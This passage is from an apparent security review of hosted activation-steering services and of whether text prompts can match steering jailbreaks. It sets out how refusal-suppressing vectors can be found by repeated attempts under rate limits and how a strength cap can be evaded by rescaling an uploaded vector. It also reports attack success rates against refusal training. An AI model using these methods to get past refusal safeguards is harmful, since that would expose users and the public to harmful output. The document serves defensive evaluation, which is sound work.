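The documented limit of 240 steering requests an hour is too high to prevent a search for a working vector. In the rough calculation for Ember, fifty attempts gave a 90% chance of success, and at this limit they would take under 13 minutes. For a request from the most resistant categories, the same chance would take about 2,300 attempts, or nearly ten hours. Only a search as large as the study's, with 100,000 replies, would be inconveniently slow, taking about 17 days. These success rates come from Llama 3.1 8B on the researchers' own machines and may not hold for the other hosted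 models.

Neuronpedia probably set the limit to ration its computing power. Lin writes in his post on the new software that the software's speed allows the site to raise rate limits, host larger models and permit longer outputs. All three changes would help researchers, but they would also help an attacker search for harmful replies faster and get more useful results.

### Terms of use and filtering

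The two rules of conduct in Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) are that users must not do anything illegal and must not abuse other users. The operators say they are "not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". The page has no rule about jailbreaks or the content of steered replies.

Neither Neuronpedia's terms nor its steering guide describes any filter on prompts, vectors or outputs. The service could be running an undocumented filter, but users and outside reviewers can't rely on that. Goodfire had at least announced filters for Ember.

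A strict filter would hinder some of the site's work. Researchers can't measure whether a cap prevents harmful replies if the host hides them. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demo is about safety-relevant features in a 27-billion-parameter model, and Lin's 2025 post describes a red-teaming prototype built from the steering interface. A host could still filter by default and exempt vetted researchers, as Goodfire offered to do for its removed features.

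Neuronpedia saves steering results in its database so that it can show them again without rerunning the model, and it promises that other users can't browse them unless someone shares a link. Its staff could presumably search the saved results for signs of an attack, though its policy lists only speed and GPU load as reasons for saving them. The results might not identify anyone, since Neuronpedia invites users who worry about privacy to sign in with a throwaway account.

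### What the service adds for an attacker

Neuronpedia looks fairly safe in terms of marginal risk, the harm that a service makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Every model it lets visitors steer is open-weight, so an attacker can download the model and apply any vector at any strength, without rate limits or records. The service adds convenience and computing power, but no new capability.

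Neuronpedia's software is also public. Since March 2025 anyone has been able to run a private copy with the same steering interface, and in August 2026 Lin released the engine that runs the models. Closing the website would therefore do very little to stop a determined attacker.

This reasoning applies only to people who set out to get harmful answers. A visitor who increases a feature's strength out of curiosity may also receive something the model would normally withhold. That visitor would never have downloaded the weights, so it doesn't matter that they are available elsewhere. The harm from such accidents is probably small on a research site that shows the unsteered reply alongside the steered one.

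Cost is a better objection to the marginal-risk argument, at least for the larger models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 GB of memory, far more than a consumer graphics card has. Compression reduces this, but a compressed copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, listed in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 TQ3 4S*, still takes up about 103 GiB. Even professional researchers find such models hard to run. *NNsight and NDIF*, which describes a shared research cluster, lists limited computing resources and engineering work among the obstacles, and a free host removes both. The saving is trivial for smaller models, since by the same calculation Gemma 2 2B needs only 4 or 5 GB and Llama 3.1 8B about 16 GB. An attacker could also run the larger models on a machine rented by the hour, at modest cost.

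A hosted interface also requires less skill. Hugging Face's *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a tutorial on steering, calls Neuronpedia the best starting point for trying it. But the interface does not show which vector will stop a model from refusing. Users would have to find one by trial and error or make one elsewhere, and someone who can compute a refusal direction can usually run the model too. A skilled user might upload a vector for others to use, though the guide does not specify whether other accounts can steer with it.

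An unskilled attacker can more easily download a copy of the model from which someone else has already removed the refusals. In a note added to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke, a software engineer, reports being told that people already make "uncensored" open models by this kind of edit. He also describes DwarfStar 4, a program for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash locally with steering built in. Its author, the programmer known as antirez, argued that steering can damage a model's abilities less than permanent changes to its weights. If he is right, a steering host has some advantage over the uncensored copies, but his free program has that advantage too.

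The marginal-risk argument would fail completely for a closed model. Goedecke points out that API users of such models have no access to the weights or activations that steering requires, and that only OpenAI could find or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5. If a developer added an upload endpoint like Neuronpedia's to a closed model, outsiders would gain a form of control they could not get by downloading anything, and the developer could not justify weak limits on the grounds that the model is already available elsewhere. Neuronpedia's open-source release makes such an endpoint easy to set up, because an organization can load its own model and open the site to the public.

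No steerable model on Neuronpedia is closed, so this last objection does not apply to the service today. The skill objection applies to all of its models, but only weakly, given the uncensored copies. The cost objection is stronger, but mainly for Llama 3.3 70B, which many people could use through a browser but could not run at home. That model dates from December 2024 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, which limits the harm free access to it can do. The concern would grow if Neuronpedia opened steering on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Goedecke considers able to compete with the low end of frontier models at coding. Its weights are also public, but far fewer people own a machine that can hold them.

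## Other hosts and what their APIs allow

Ember and Neuronpedia offered steering on open-weight models, which attackers could also have steered on their own machines. In mid-2024 Anthropic invited outside developers to steer Claude, whose weights are secret. Ramp Labs' Steer and the National Deep Inference Fabric also let outsiders control the activations of open-weight models. A company that runs such a model itself can add similar control with free software. There are probably other hosts, since such projects are often small experiments with little publicity.

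### Anthropic's preview for Claude

Anthropic took applications for its Beta Steering API through an online form, which was available by 12 July 2024, more than five months before Goodfire launched Ember. Anthropic asked applicants who they were and what they planned to do, and warned that it could not admit everyone. It offered successful applicants "a subset of Claude's internal features" to steer with, along with documentation, example code and possibly a shared chat channel.

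Applicants had to agree not to use the API in production systems or in apps for their own customers. They also agreed not to use steering to cause harm or to "bypass Claude's ethical training". Anthropic could monitor what they did and withdraw their access at any time, for any reason.

The rule about ethical training shows that Anthropic saw steering as a possible jailbreak more than a year before Korznikov and colleagues published their study. But the rule covered only deliberate attempts, so a developer who accidentally weakened Claude's refusals by turning up a harmless-looking feature would not have broken it. The ban on customer-facing apps meant that such accidents would affect only the testers.

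It is hard to judge how much protection the limited choice of features gave. Anthropic did not explain in its form how it chose the features, how many there were, whether testers could combine them or how much they could amplify them. Even if Anthropic left out features with harmful labels, as Goodfire did, the remaining ones may have weakened refusal, as Ember's did. But Korznikov and colleagues did not test Claude, which may be more or less robust than Llama.

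Monitoring was probably the better safeguard. Ember's models could be tested privately, but Claude could not, so a tester looking for a feature that broke refusal would have had to send harmful requests repeatedly through the API from an account Anthropic had approved. Because there were few testers, Anthropic could have noticed this fairly easily.

The preview's outcome is unclear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* reported the offer and repeated Anthropic's warning that it might change or discontinue the API. Neither the form nor the article gives the number of developers admitted, the version of Claude they could steer or a closing date.

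### What ordinary commercial APIs offer instead

By 2026 the standard commercial services apparently did not offer steering. *The Fabric*, a page from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) dated no later than 29 April 2026, describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services whose users "cannot observe or alter any internal computations". Goedecke makes the same point about closed models in general. These are broad statements, and NDIF was promoting an alternative, so they are weaker evidence than a check of every parameter in each company's API. They also leave out the many companies that sell access to open-weight models, and any of those companies could have added a steering option.

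Commercial APIs do commonly offer the output controls described earlier (token probabilities, prefilled openings and token biases), none of which lets the customer set activations directly. A token bias comes closest to steering, because the software adds it again at every step of the reply. The difference is where it adds it. Let h be the state after the last layer and U the matrix that turns this state into scores for the next token. Leaving aside normalisation, adding a steering vector at this point gives

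U(h + αv) = Uh + αUv

The result is the usual scores, Uh, plus a fixed list of changes, αUv. A token bias is also a fixed list of changes to the scores, so steering at the end of the network can have the same effect as a token bias. In the two-word example at the start of this report, the stream held only the scores, so biases on "contract" and "wedding" would have produced the same probabilities as the steering vector.

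A vector added at an earlier layer passes through the remaining attention steps and MLPs, so its effect on the scores depends on the text. It can change how the model interprets a request before the model writes its first word. A token bias can block the words that usually begin a refusal, but it doesn't change how the model interprets the request, so the model may refuse in other words.

Some inference software can run a small program on the scores at every step, which allows more complicated rules than a fixed bias, such as forcing the reply into a certain format. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes this for Dynamo, the company's software for serving models. Like a token bias, the program acts too late to alter the activations.

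Fine-tuning can come much closer to steering, depending on what the host accepts. Besides training examples, some hosts of open-weight models accept a finished LoRA adapter, a small file of changes to the weights that the customer has made elsewhere. In the simplest kind of adapter, the change to a weight matrix W consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. A layer that used to turn its input x into Wx then produces

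Wx + (b·x)a

The adapter adds the vector a, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. If that number stays roughly constant from token to token, the effect is nearly the same as steering with a. The permanent weight edit that Arditi and colleagues used to suppress refusal also has this form, because it subtracts the component along the refusal direction from each matrix's output.

An adapter changes the model's weights, so it is not activation steering in the sense used here, but the distinction matters less for a security review. A host that accepts customers' own adapters gives them a lot of control over activations, even if its API has no steering parameter. Adapters are also as hard to judge by inspection as steering vectors, since both are files of numbers. As with Neuronpedia, the model is open-weight, so an attacker mainly gains computing power and convenience.

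### Steer, which builds a vector from a word

Ramp Labs, part of the finance-software company Ramp, runs a public website called Steer that creates steering vectors on request. A visitor types a concept, or picks one from a gallery that includes existentialism and Elon Musk, and then chats with a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B steered to keep bringing up that concept. The website was live in August 2026.

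Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* explains how the service makes its vectors. For each concept, it uses about 70 pairs of sentences that have the same structure but different topics. One pair for expense management contrasts tracking receipts with tracking workouts. The software turns the pairs into a vector using the contrasting-prompts method described at the start of this report, so the visitor supplies only the concept's name.

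Visitors also choose a strength of low, medium or strong, but they cannot choose the layers or enter their own vector. Steer gives more access than a menu but less than an upload service. Visitors can request almost any concept, as with an upload, but the service supplies the vector for it.

Ramp Labs tested many settings to find ones that kept the replies readable. It first used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which switched to Chinese under strong steering. It then moved to the larger Gemma model and generated 1,280 replies, covering every combination of eight choices of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts. A language model rated the replies for coherence and for how strongly the concept came through. Adding the vector at a few widely spaced layers worked best, with no unusable replies even at the highest strength tested. Steering one long block of neighbouring layers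 late in the network ruined every reply at a lower strength.

These tests did not measure refusal. Ordinary visitors benefit from coherent replies, but an attacker needs them too, so a service that has tuned its settings to keep strongly steered text coherent could make a successful jailbreak easier to use. It is not known whether Steer's vectors weaken Gemma's refusals, since Korznikov and colleagues did not test any Gemma model.

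Ramp Labs also ran into a problem that affects any host with a limit on steering strength. The vector for "marine biology" was much longer than the one for "absurdism", so the same strength setting pushed the model too hard in the first case and had barely any effect in the second. The size of the push is

|α| · ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector. At a strength of 0.5, a vector of length 2 moves the activations by 1, and a vector of length 10 moves them by 5. Ramp Labs responded by testing its three presets on a range of concepts, which makes the pushes acceptable without making them equal.

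If a service lets users upload vectors, they can get around a cap on the strength setting α by multiplying every number in the vector by ten. The host therefore has to cap α times the vector's length, or rescale every uploaded vector to a standard length first. Neuronpedia's default method adds the vector at the length the user gave it, so a limit on α alone would achieve little there.

Ramp Labs describes no filter on concepts, prompts or replies. A list of banned concepts would probably catch some obvious misuse, but harmless concepts can weaken refusal too, which is also the weakness of Ember's menu. Without a documented API, a large automated search is less convenient than on Neuronpedia, but still possible.

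Steer also shows how cheaply a company can offer this kind of access. Ramp Labs treats it as an experiment that brings in no revenue, so it doesn't keep GPUs running for it all day. Instead, it stores a snapshot of the GPU's memory with Gemma already loaded. When a visitor arrives, the service restores the snapshot and loads that visitor's vector, which takes 5 to 12 seconds. Loading the model from scratch would take one to two minutes.

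### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers far more control than any of the services above. It is designed to let them experiment on the internals of models too large for their own computers. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it.

Researchers write these experiments in Python with a free library called nnsight. Their code specifies which activations to read and which to change, and at what point in the model's computation. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that the library turns these instructions into an "intervention graph", which it can send to NDIF to run on a model that many users share. NDIF then returns the results. Researchers can develop an experiment with a small model on their own computer and run the same code on a large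 one remotely.

NDIF lets users examine and change every step of a model's computation. A Neuronpedia user who wants to make a vector from contrasting prompts has to compute it elsewhere and upload it for a single layer. An NDIF user can record the activations, compute the vector and apply it at any number of layers, all on the same hosted model. That is enough to repeat Arditi and colleagues' refusal-removal experiment, and it amounts to what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

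NDIF also hosts larger models than Neuronpedia. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and includes an offer to load other models on request. The largest language model named, Llama 3.1 405B, needs about 810 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, nearly six times as much as Llama 3.3 70B. Few people could run it themselves, so free access saves an attacker more money here than on Neuronpedia. But all of these models are open-weight, and none is close to the best models of late 2026.

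NDIF's main safeguard is a limit on who may use it. According to *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computers are for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator and who create an account through CILogin, a login service for researchers. *Get Started* sounds less strict, inviting readers to register for a free key and describing all the models as "open for public use". That phrase may refer to the models rather than to who can register, in which case the two pages agree. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation of an independent software library, noted in April 2026 that NDIF restricted access to users based in the US. This suggests that NDIF enforces some restriction, though it may not be the one on its website.

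On these introductory pages, NDIF asks users to cite its paper and report their publications, but it gives no rules about harmful prompts or outputs and describes no filter. Users may have to accept further terms when they register. For this kind of service, checking users makes more sense than checking vectors. Users write their own code, so there is no preset list of vectors to moderate, and a researcher who studies how refusal works has a good reason to switch it off. If NDIF knows who its users are and keeps records of their experiments, it can at least investigate misuse afterwards, which is harder for Neuronpedia because its users can create throwaway accounts.

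### Adding steering to self-hosted models

Any company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could offer steering to its customers. How much work this takes depends on its inference software, the program that loads the model and answers requests. Three widely used programs are vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp.

The main technical difficulty is that fast inference software processes many requests at once. Suppose it handles 300 tokens from three customers in one pass, and only the second customer has asked for steering. The software must find that customer's tokens, perhaps numbers 101 to 180, and add the vector only to those. A mistake would let one customer's vector change another customer's replies. Research tools often avoid this problem by using slower software that serves one user at a time.

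vLLM does not support steering by itself, as Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM Hook v0*, point out. It can read activations, though. vLLM's *extract hidden states* describes an option that saves them to a file for individual requests. Someone with access to those files could compute a steering vector, but they would have to apply it elsewhere.

Ko and Chen, who work at IBM, wrote a free plug-in to fill the gap. It can apply steering in offline experiments and on a running vLLM server, according to IBM's *vLLM.hook*. Ko and Chen's slides *vLLM.hook* (2026) present a demonstration on a small Microsoft model, in which the task took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering. Steering with Hugging Face's standard library took about 25 seconds. This was one test on one small model by the plug-in's own developers, but it suggests that speed is no longer a serious obstacle.

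A second plug-in, vLLM-Lens, comes closer to a ready-made steering API. Alan Cooney developed it, and the source code is on the UK AI Security Institute's GitHub account. According to Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a request can include its own vector and specify the layer, token positions and strength for applying it. The plug-in changes only that request's part of the shared batch, and it can also return activations to the user.

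*vLLM-Lens*, the plug-in's announcement, reports that the plug-in ran on models with up to a trillion parameters and was about 20% slower than plain vLLM on a single GPU. Both results come from experiments that read activations, so performance when steering may differ. The developers made the tool for research, including safety audits in which an investigator questions a model while examining its internals.

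vLLM-Lens registers itself with vLLM as soon as someone installs it, and Cooney's instructions mention no separate permission for steering. An operator who installed it for internal research, and then let customers send requests directly to the same server, might therefore accept their vectors without meaning to. Many commercial services put another program in front of the model that passes on only the fields it recognises, which would prevent this. Operators who use such plug-ins should still check that a request with a steering vector fails when it comes from an ordinary customer account.

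SGLang has less direct support. SGLang's *Model Hooks*, documentation that accompanied a proposed change to the program, describes how an operator can attach code to chosen parts of a model. The proposal lists logging and debugging as uses, but the code can also change a layer's output, which is enough for steering. The operator attaches the code when the server starts, and it runs on every pass for every user. SGLang also has a general plug-in system that can insert code before or after any SGLang function. With either method, an operator who wanted to let each customer choose a vector would have to write code to keep customers' requests separate.

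llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on personal computers, does have built-in steering. It calls steering vectors "control vectors". The manual page that Debian publishes for its server lists options for loading one or more of them at start-up, each with its own strength. They then apply to everything the server does.

In December 2024 a user asked llama.cpp's developers to make control vectors adjustable through the server's API (*Feature Request*, 2024). The user steered the model for creative writing and had built a web page with sliders for the different vectors, but the server had to restart and reload the model every time a slider moved. The API already allowed changes to the strength of LoRA adapters without a restart, and the user wanted the same for control vectors. The request was still open on 26 May 2026.

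A company using llama.cpp could copy this arrangement for a single customer, but it would be impractical for a public service because everyone would share the same settings and wait for every restart. An operator using vLLM and one of the plug-ins could probably offer steering with individual settings after modest work. As far as the documentation above shows, the standard versions of the three programs don't include an option to give each customer this control. vLLM and SGLang change quickly, and later versions may add one.

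### The hosts compared

The table gives the latest date to which the information about each host applies. "None described" means that the host's public description mentions no safeguard, though the host may still have one.

| Host | Model | Weights | What the user may set | Safeguards | Status | Information as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Beta Steering API | Claude, version not given | Closed | Features from a subset; limits on strength not given | Selected developers, monitoring, revocable access, no production use, ban on bypassing Claude's ethical training | Limited preview; later history unclear | 12 July 2024 |
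| Goodfire's Ember | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Open | Features from a menu and their strengths | Harmful features removed; filters on inputs and outputs announced | Retired | February 2026 |
| Neuronpedia | Several models, including Llama 3.3 70B | Open | Features or uploaded vectors, strength and steering method | 240 steering requests an hour; no content filter described | Running | Late November 2026 |
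| Ramp Labs' Steer | Gemma 3 27B | Open | Any named concept and one of three strengths | None described | Running as an experiment | 20 August 2026 |
| NDIF | Llama 3.1 models up to 405B, DeepSeek-R1 models, gpt-oss-20B and others | Open | Any change to any step of the computation | Account required; US affiliation or collaborator | Running | 29 April 2026 |
| Standard ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini services | Various | Closed | No control over activations, according to NDIF | Not applicable to steering | Running | 29 April 2026 |

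## Whether text alone can reproduce steering

Most users of a hosted model can only send it text. If an attacker could write prompts with the same effect on a model as steering vectors, every steering jailbreak would also threaten text-only services. Researchers often treat a successful steering attack as a sign that a model's safety training is fragile in general, but this follows only if prompts can exploit the same weakness.

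Mishra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is almost surely no prompt that would put an unsteered model in exactly the same internal state as a steered one. However, an attacker only needs a harmful answer, and many different internal states can lead to the same answer, so the theorem doesn't rule out getting that answer with a prompt alone.

### Why a steered state has no matching prompt

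Every model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, for example, allows 128,000 prompts of one token and about 16 billion of two. At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one state. The space of states is continuous, because each of a state's d numbers can take any value, so prompts reach only isolated points in it. Even if prompts could be any length, they would still be countable (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), and a countable set of points takes up no volume.

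Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different states at their last token. "Almost surely" means with probability 1. Exceptions are possible, but as unlikely as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and getting exactly 0.5.

Their proof takes two prompts, p and q, and measures the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights w:

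D(w) = ‖h_p(w) − h_q(w)‖²

The two states are identical only where D is zero. A transformer consists of smooth operations such as multiplication, addition and exponentials, so D is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing, for any pair of prompts, weights that give the two prompts different states. A model's random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not make the states identical.

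The theorem covers basic gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with more elaborate versions, so tests on trained models are also useful. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in each of six models, about five billion pairs per model, and found no two identical. Their algorithm, SipIt, reconstructs a prompt from a model's states. Given the states of 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token.

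Steering adds a vector to one of these isolated points. Suppose a state were a single number and a model had only three prompts, with states 1, 4 and 9. Only shifts of 3, 5, 8 and their negatives would move one of these states exactly onto another. A shift chosen at random from all the real numbers would almost surely be none of these, so the steered state would not match any prompt's state. An actual model's state has thousands of numbers, and all of them would have to match at once.

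To prove this for a transformer, Mishra and colleagues replace D with the squared distance between an ordinary state and a steered one:

g = ‖h_q − (h̃_p + αv)‖²

Here h̃_p is the state the model computes for a token of prompt p after steering has altered the earlier tokens. When α = 0, g equals D, which is nonzero somewhere. Since g is also real-analytic, it is zero only on a set with no volume, so an exact match has probability zero.

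### Random, averaged and adversarial vectors

This argument applies directly to a random vector, like those Korznikov and colleagues used as a baseline. A vector made by subtracting averages needs a separate proof, because it is computed from the model's own states. The result would be false for a single pair of prompts. If v is the state for "Love" minus the state for "Hate", adding v at strength 1 to the "Hate" state gives exactly the "Love" state. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each set. They also assume that the prompts are not all the same length and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set.

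According to the paper, these assumptions hold for all practical sets of prompts. Taken literally, the token assumption does not hold for chat models, which wrap every prompt in the same template tokens. The theorem probably still holds for them. In the part of the proof that compares final tokens, the assumption rules out the case where every prompt in one set ends in one token and every prompt in the other set ends in a different one. A shared template gives both sets the same ending, so the final tokens cancel out in the comparison.

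An adversary could also design a vector to produce a match, as in the single-pair example. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next token. The vector equals the gap between the two states at one position, and the gap at the next position is almost surely different.

This last result depends on the vector staying the same from token to token. If the vector can change at every token, steering can reproduce the activations that any prompt would cause, by adding the difference the prompt would have made. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting in this way, as an intervention on activations that depends on the prompt and on the reply so far. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves a narrower result, that changing the state of one existing token can have the same effect on a single attention output as adding another token to the prompt, provided that the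 other states stay fixed. Both results concern steering that imitates a prompt, so neither helps someone who has only text.

### Limits of the proof

The theorems cover adding a vector at every token position. They do not directly cover removing a direction, which Arditi and colleagues did to suppress refusal, but a similar argument probably applies. Removal makes the state's component along the refusal direction exactly zero, while an ordinary prompt would almost surely produce a nonzero component. Neuronpedia's projection cap is an exception, because it leaves the prompt's state unchanged when the projection is below the ceiling.

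The proof makes a larger idealisation by treating activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. A state made up of 2,048 numbers stored in 16 bits each has at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2³³⁹⁰⁰ different prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some must share a last-token state. Anyone is unlikely to find such a pair by chance, but on real hardware "almost surely" no longer means that the probability of a shared state is exactly zero.

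A quantised model stores its numbers at low precision to save memory, so its rounding is coarser. Mishra and colleagues exclude quantisation from their theoretical claim. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no pairs of prompts with identical last-token states in Llama 3 or Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but found some with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights instead of the activations and found no identical states even at 4 bits.

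This exclusion matters because hosts often quantise large models. But even if two prompts share a state in a quantised model, it doesn't follow that any prompt can match a steered state. Mishra and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of one of their models and found no such match, so there is no sign yet that quantisation lets a text-only attacker reproduce steering.

### Attempts to find a matching prompt

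Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 billion). They tested one vector that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. They used small models because their search tried every token in the vocabulary.

SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When forced to choose the token with the nearest state at each position, it usually reconstructed the original prompt with at most small differences. The models responded normally to the reconstructed prompts, refusing the harmful requests.

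This is strong evidence for prompts that line up with the original from the first token. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so a search of the whole vocabulary covers every possibility there. But SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so it could not find a longer prompt with extra text at the start that produced the steered states at later positions.

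To test longer prompts, the researchers placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the request. Such examples can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If they worked the same way as steering, the model's activations should have moved towards the steered ones as the attack became more successful. In the Llama model, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the researchers added more, while attack success rose at 32 and 64 examples. In the other models, the distance increased only slightly, and attack success followed a different pattern.

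Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering achieve a similar end by "different means". That conclusion goes further than their measurement supports, because they compared whole states, and 64 examples change much more about a state than whether the model will refuse. Suppose a state has two numbers, one for the tendency to refuse and one for everything else in the conversation. A harmful request alone gives (5, 0), and steering changes it to (0, 0). If adding the examples gives (0, 12), they have removed the tendency to refuse as completely as steering did, but the resulting state is 12 away from the steered one, while the original state was 5 away.

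Other research suggests that text attacks and steering often act on the same part of the model. Arditi and colleagues found that a string of text that stopped a small Qwen model from refusing also strongly suppressed the refusal direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reran successful prompts from four attack methods while resetting the model's refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests, which effectively disabled all four attacks. Two attacks can therefore share an important mechanism even if the model's whole internal state differs between them. Measuring the change along the refusal direction in the experiment with examples would show whether that happened there too.

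Mishra and colleagues also tried several other ways to find a matching prompt, including a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to improve their results, but none reproduced the steered activations. These tests were preliminary, and they acknowledge that no practical search can prove that a matching prompt does not exist, so that claim depends on the theorem.

### The same reply from different states

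In the two-word example at the start of this report, the state held the scores for "contract" and "wedding", and steering changed it to (1.5, 2). Perhaps no prompt gives exactly that state. But if the software always picks the most probable token, it writes "wedding" whenever the second score is larger, so a prompt that gives (0, 1) works just as well. The states that produce "wedding" fill half of the plane, so even if prompts can reach only isolated points, some of those points can easily fall in that half.

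*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found something similar in real models. As its experiments moved gradually from one internal state to another, the output barely changed within large regions of the space, then changed sharply at the boundaries. Larger models and longer training made the boundaries sharper. A prompt might only need to put the model in the same region as the steered state to copy the effect of steering. The study does not establish whether prompts can reach the regions where jailbreak vectors take a model, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

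According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), large groups of different steering vectors have indistinguishable effects on a model's behavior. A prompt that fails to match the internal state produced by one of these vectors may still produce the behavior they share.

A prompt probably cannot exactly match a steered model's output probabilities either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token, and similar reasoning would probably apply to a prompt and a steered model. This hardly limits an attacker, though. A model that gives "wedding" a probability of 62% and one that gives it 63% will usually write the same word. A harmful answer also does not have to match the steered model's answer word for word, since the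 same instructions are useful in many wordings.

In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply into the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced the text exactly, but its activations still did not match the steered ones, which confirms that identical text can come from different internal states. The method is useless as an attack because the attacker must already have the reply.

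The paper does not always distinguish behavior from internal states. One figure caption claims that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which is true only if "behavior" means the exact internal states. The paper is more careful elsewhere, acknowledging that text jailbreaks may work as well as steering without producing similar internal states. It also leaves open how close a prompt can come to a steered state without matching it.

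### How well text can imitate a vector

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a later bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, tested such approximate matches by searching for text that would change a model's activations in nearly the same way as a chosen vector. The search required white-box access, but the resulting text could be used in a prompt without that access. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, on 30 ordinary prompts for the German vector and 22 harmful requests for the anti-refusal vector.

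| Measure of success | Steering vector | Text that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is in German | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Reply contains no refusal phrase | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| HarmBench classifier counts the request as answered | 50.0% | 27.3% |

The text reproduced the German vector's effect almost completely. The other three models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, replied in German to at least 96% of the prompts. The text was much less effective at imitating the anti-refusal vector. According to the classifier, Gemma answered 6 of the 22 requests with the text and 11 with the vector. Without either, the four models each answered one to three requests. These samples are small, but they show that text can reproduce part of a steering jailbreak's effect.

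This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the thesis looked for similar states and the theorem concerns identical ones. The thesis also had an easier target, since it applied the vector only at a few token positions just before the reply, whereas Mishra and colleagues steer at every position. But a longer search improved the results, so 27.3% is not the most that text can achieve.

Imitating a vector was not clearly better than an ordinary text attack. The thesis compared its method with a well-known automated attack that searches for text that makes the model begin its reply with a chosen phrase. That attack did worse than the thesis's method on Gemma, at 13.6%, but better on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 50.0% against 40.9%. An attacker with text-only access therefore doesn't need to reproduce steering to jailbreak a model.

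The imitation would also be hard to use against a closed model, because the attacker would have to find the text on a different model and it might not transfer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tested single texts designed to work on many requests. They succeeded on 30 to 65% of requests to the model they were found on. On related models, the rate fell to 10% or less in the Gemma and Llama families and to between 9% and 40% in the Qwen family.

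### Inferring one weakness from the other

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with an attack that forces the model to begin its reply in a particular way. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 3.8% without an attack, 92.8% with the forced opening and 99.0% with steering. They also tested a version of the model that had gone through latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's activations during training and teach it to behave safely anyway. On that version, the rate was 0% both without an attack and with the forced opening, but 91% with steering.

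These rates probably overstate how much harmful material the models produced, because the researchers counted any reply without a common refusal phrase as a success, and such a reply can still be evasive or useless. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.7% of the harmful requests by this measure without any attack. Korznikov and colleagues, who used different requests and a language model as judge, found that it answered none without an attack. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, one attack on Gemma 2 2B avoided refusal phrases in every reply, but the HarmBench classifier counted only 4.5% of the requests as answered.

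The six-point difference between the forced opening and steering on the original Llama model therefore means little. The result for the adversarially trained version is harder to dismiss. That model had refused every request, but under steering 91% of its replies contained no refusal phrases, though some of the steered replies may have been useless. Its training protected it from the forced opening and was meant to make it robust to disturbed activations, but did not stop steering from suppressing its refusals.

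A successful steering attack is thus poor evidence that a model has a weakness that text can exploit. The adversarially trained model failed under steering but not under the forced opening. However, the forced opening is only one alternative attack, and a different prompt might have worked. It also requires a host that lets users prefill the reply, which a text-only user can't do. The developer of a closed model still has reason to follow up a steering jailbreak by testing prompts that might suppress the same refusal direction. Those tests are better evidence about text-only users than the steering result is.

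A model that resists text attacks may also still be vulnerable to steering, and the evidence for this is more direct. The adversarially trained model would have passed a test that used only the forced opening, but would have failed once its host gave users a suitable vector. Existing results from text attacks therefore can't show that a model is ready for a steering API, which is why Mishra and colleagues want evaluators to report success rates for text attacks and steering separately. Their theorem doesn't settle what text can do once an operator has already steered the model, because it compares steered states with those that prompts produce in an unsteered model.

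## When the operator steers the model and the attacker only writes prompts

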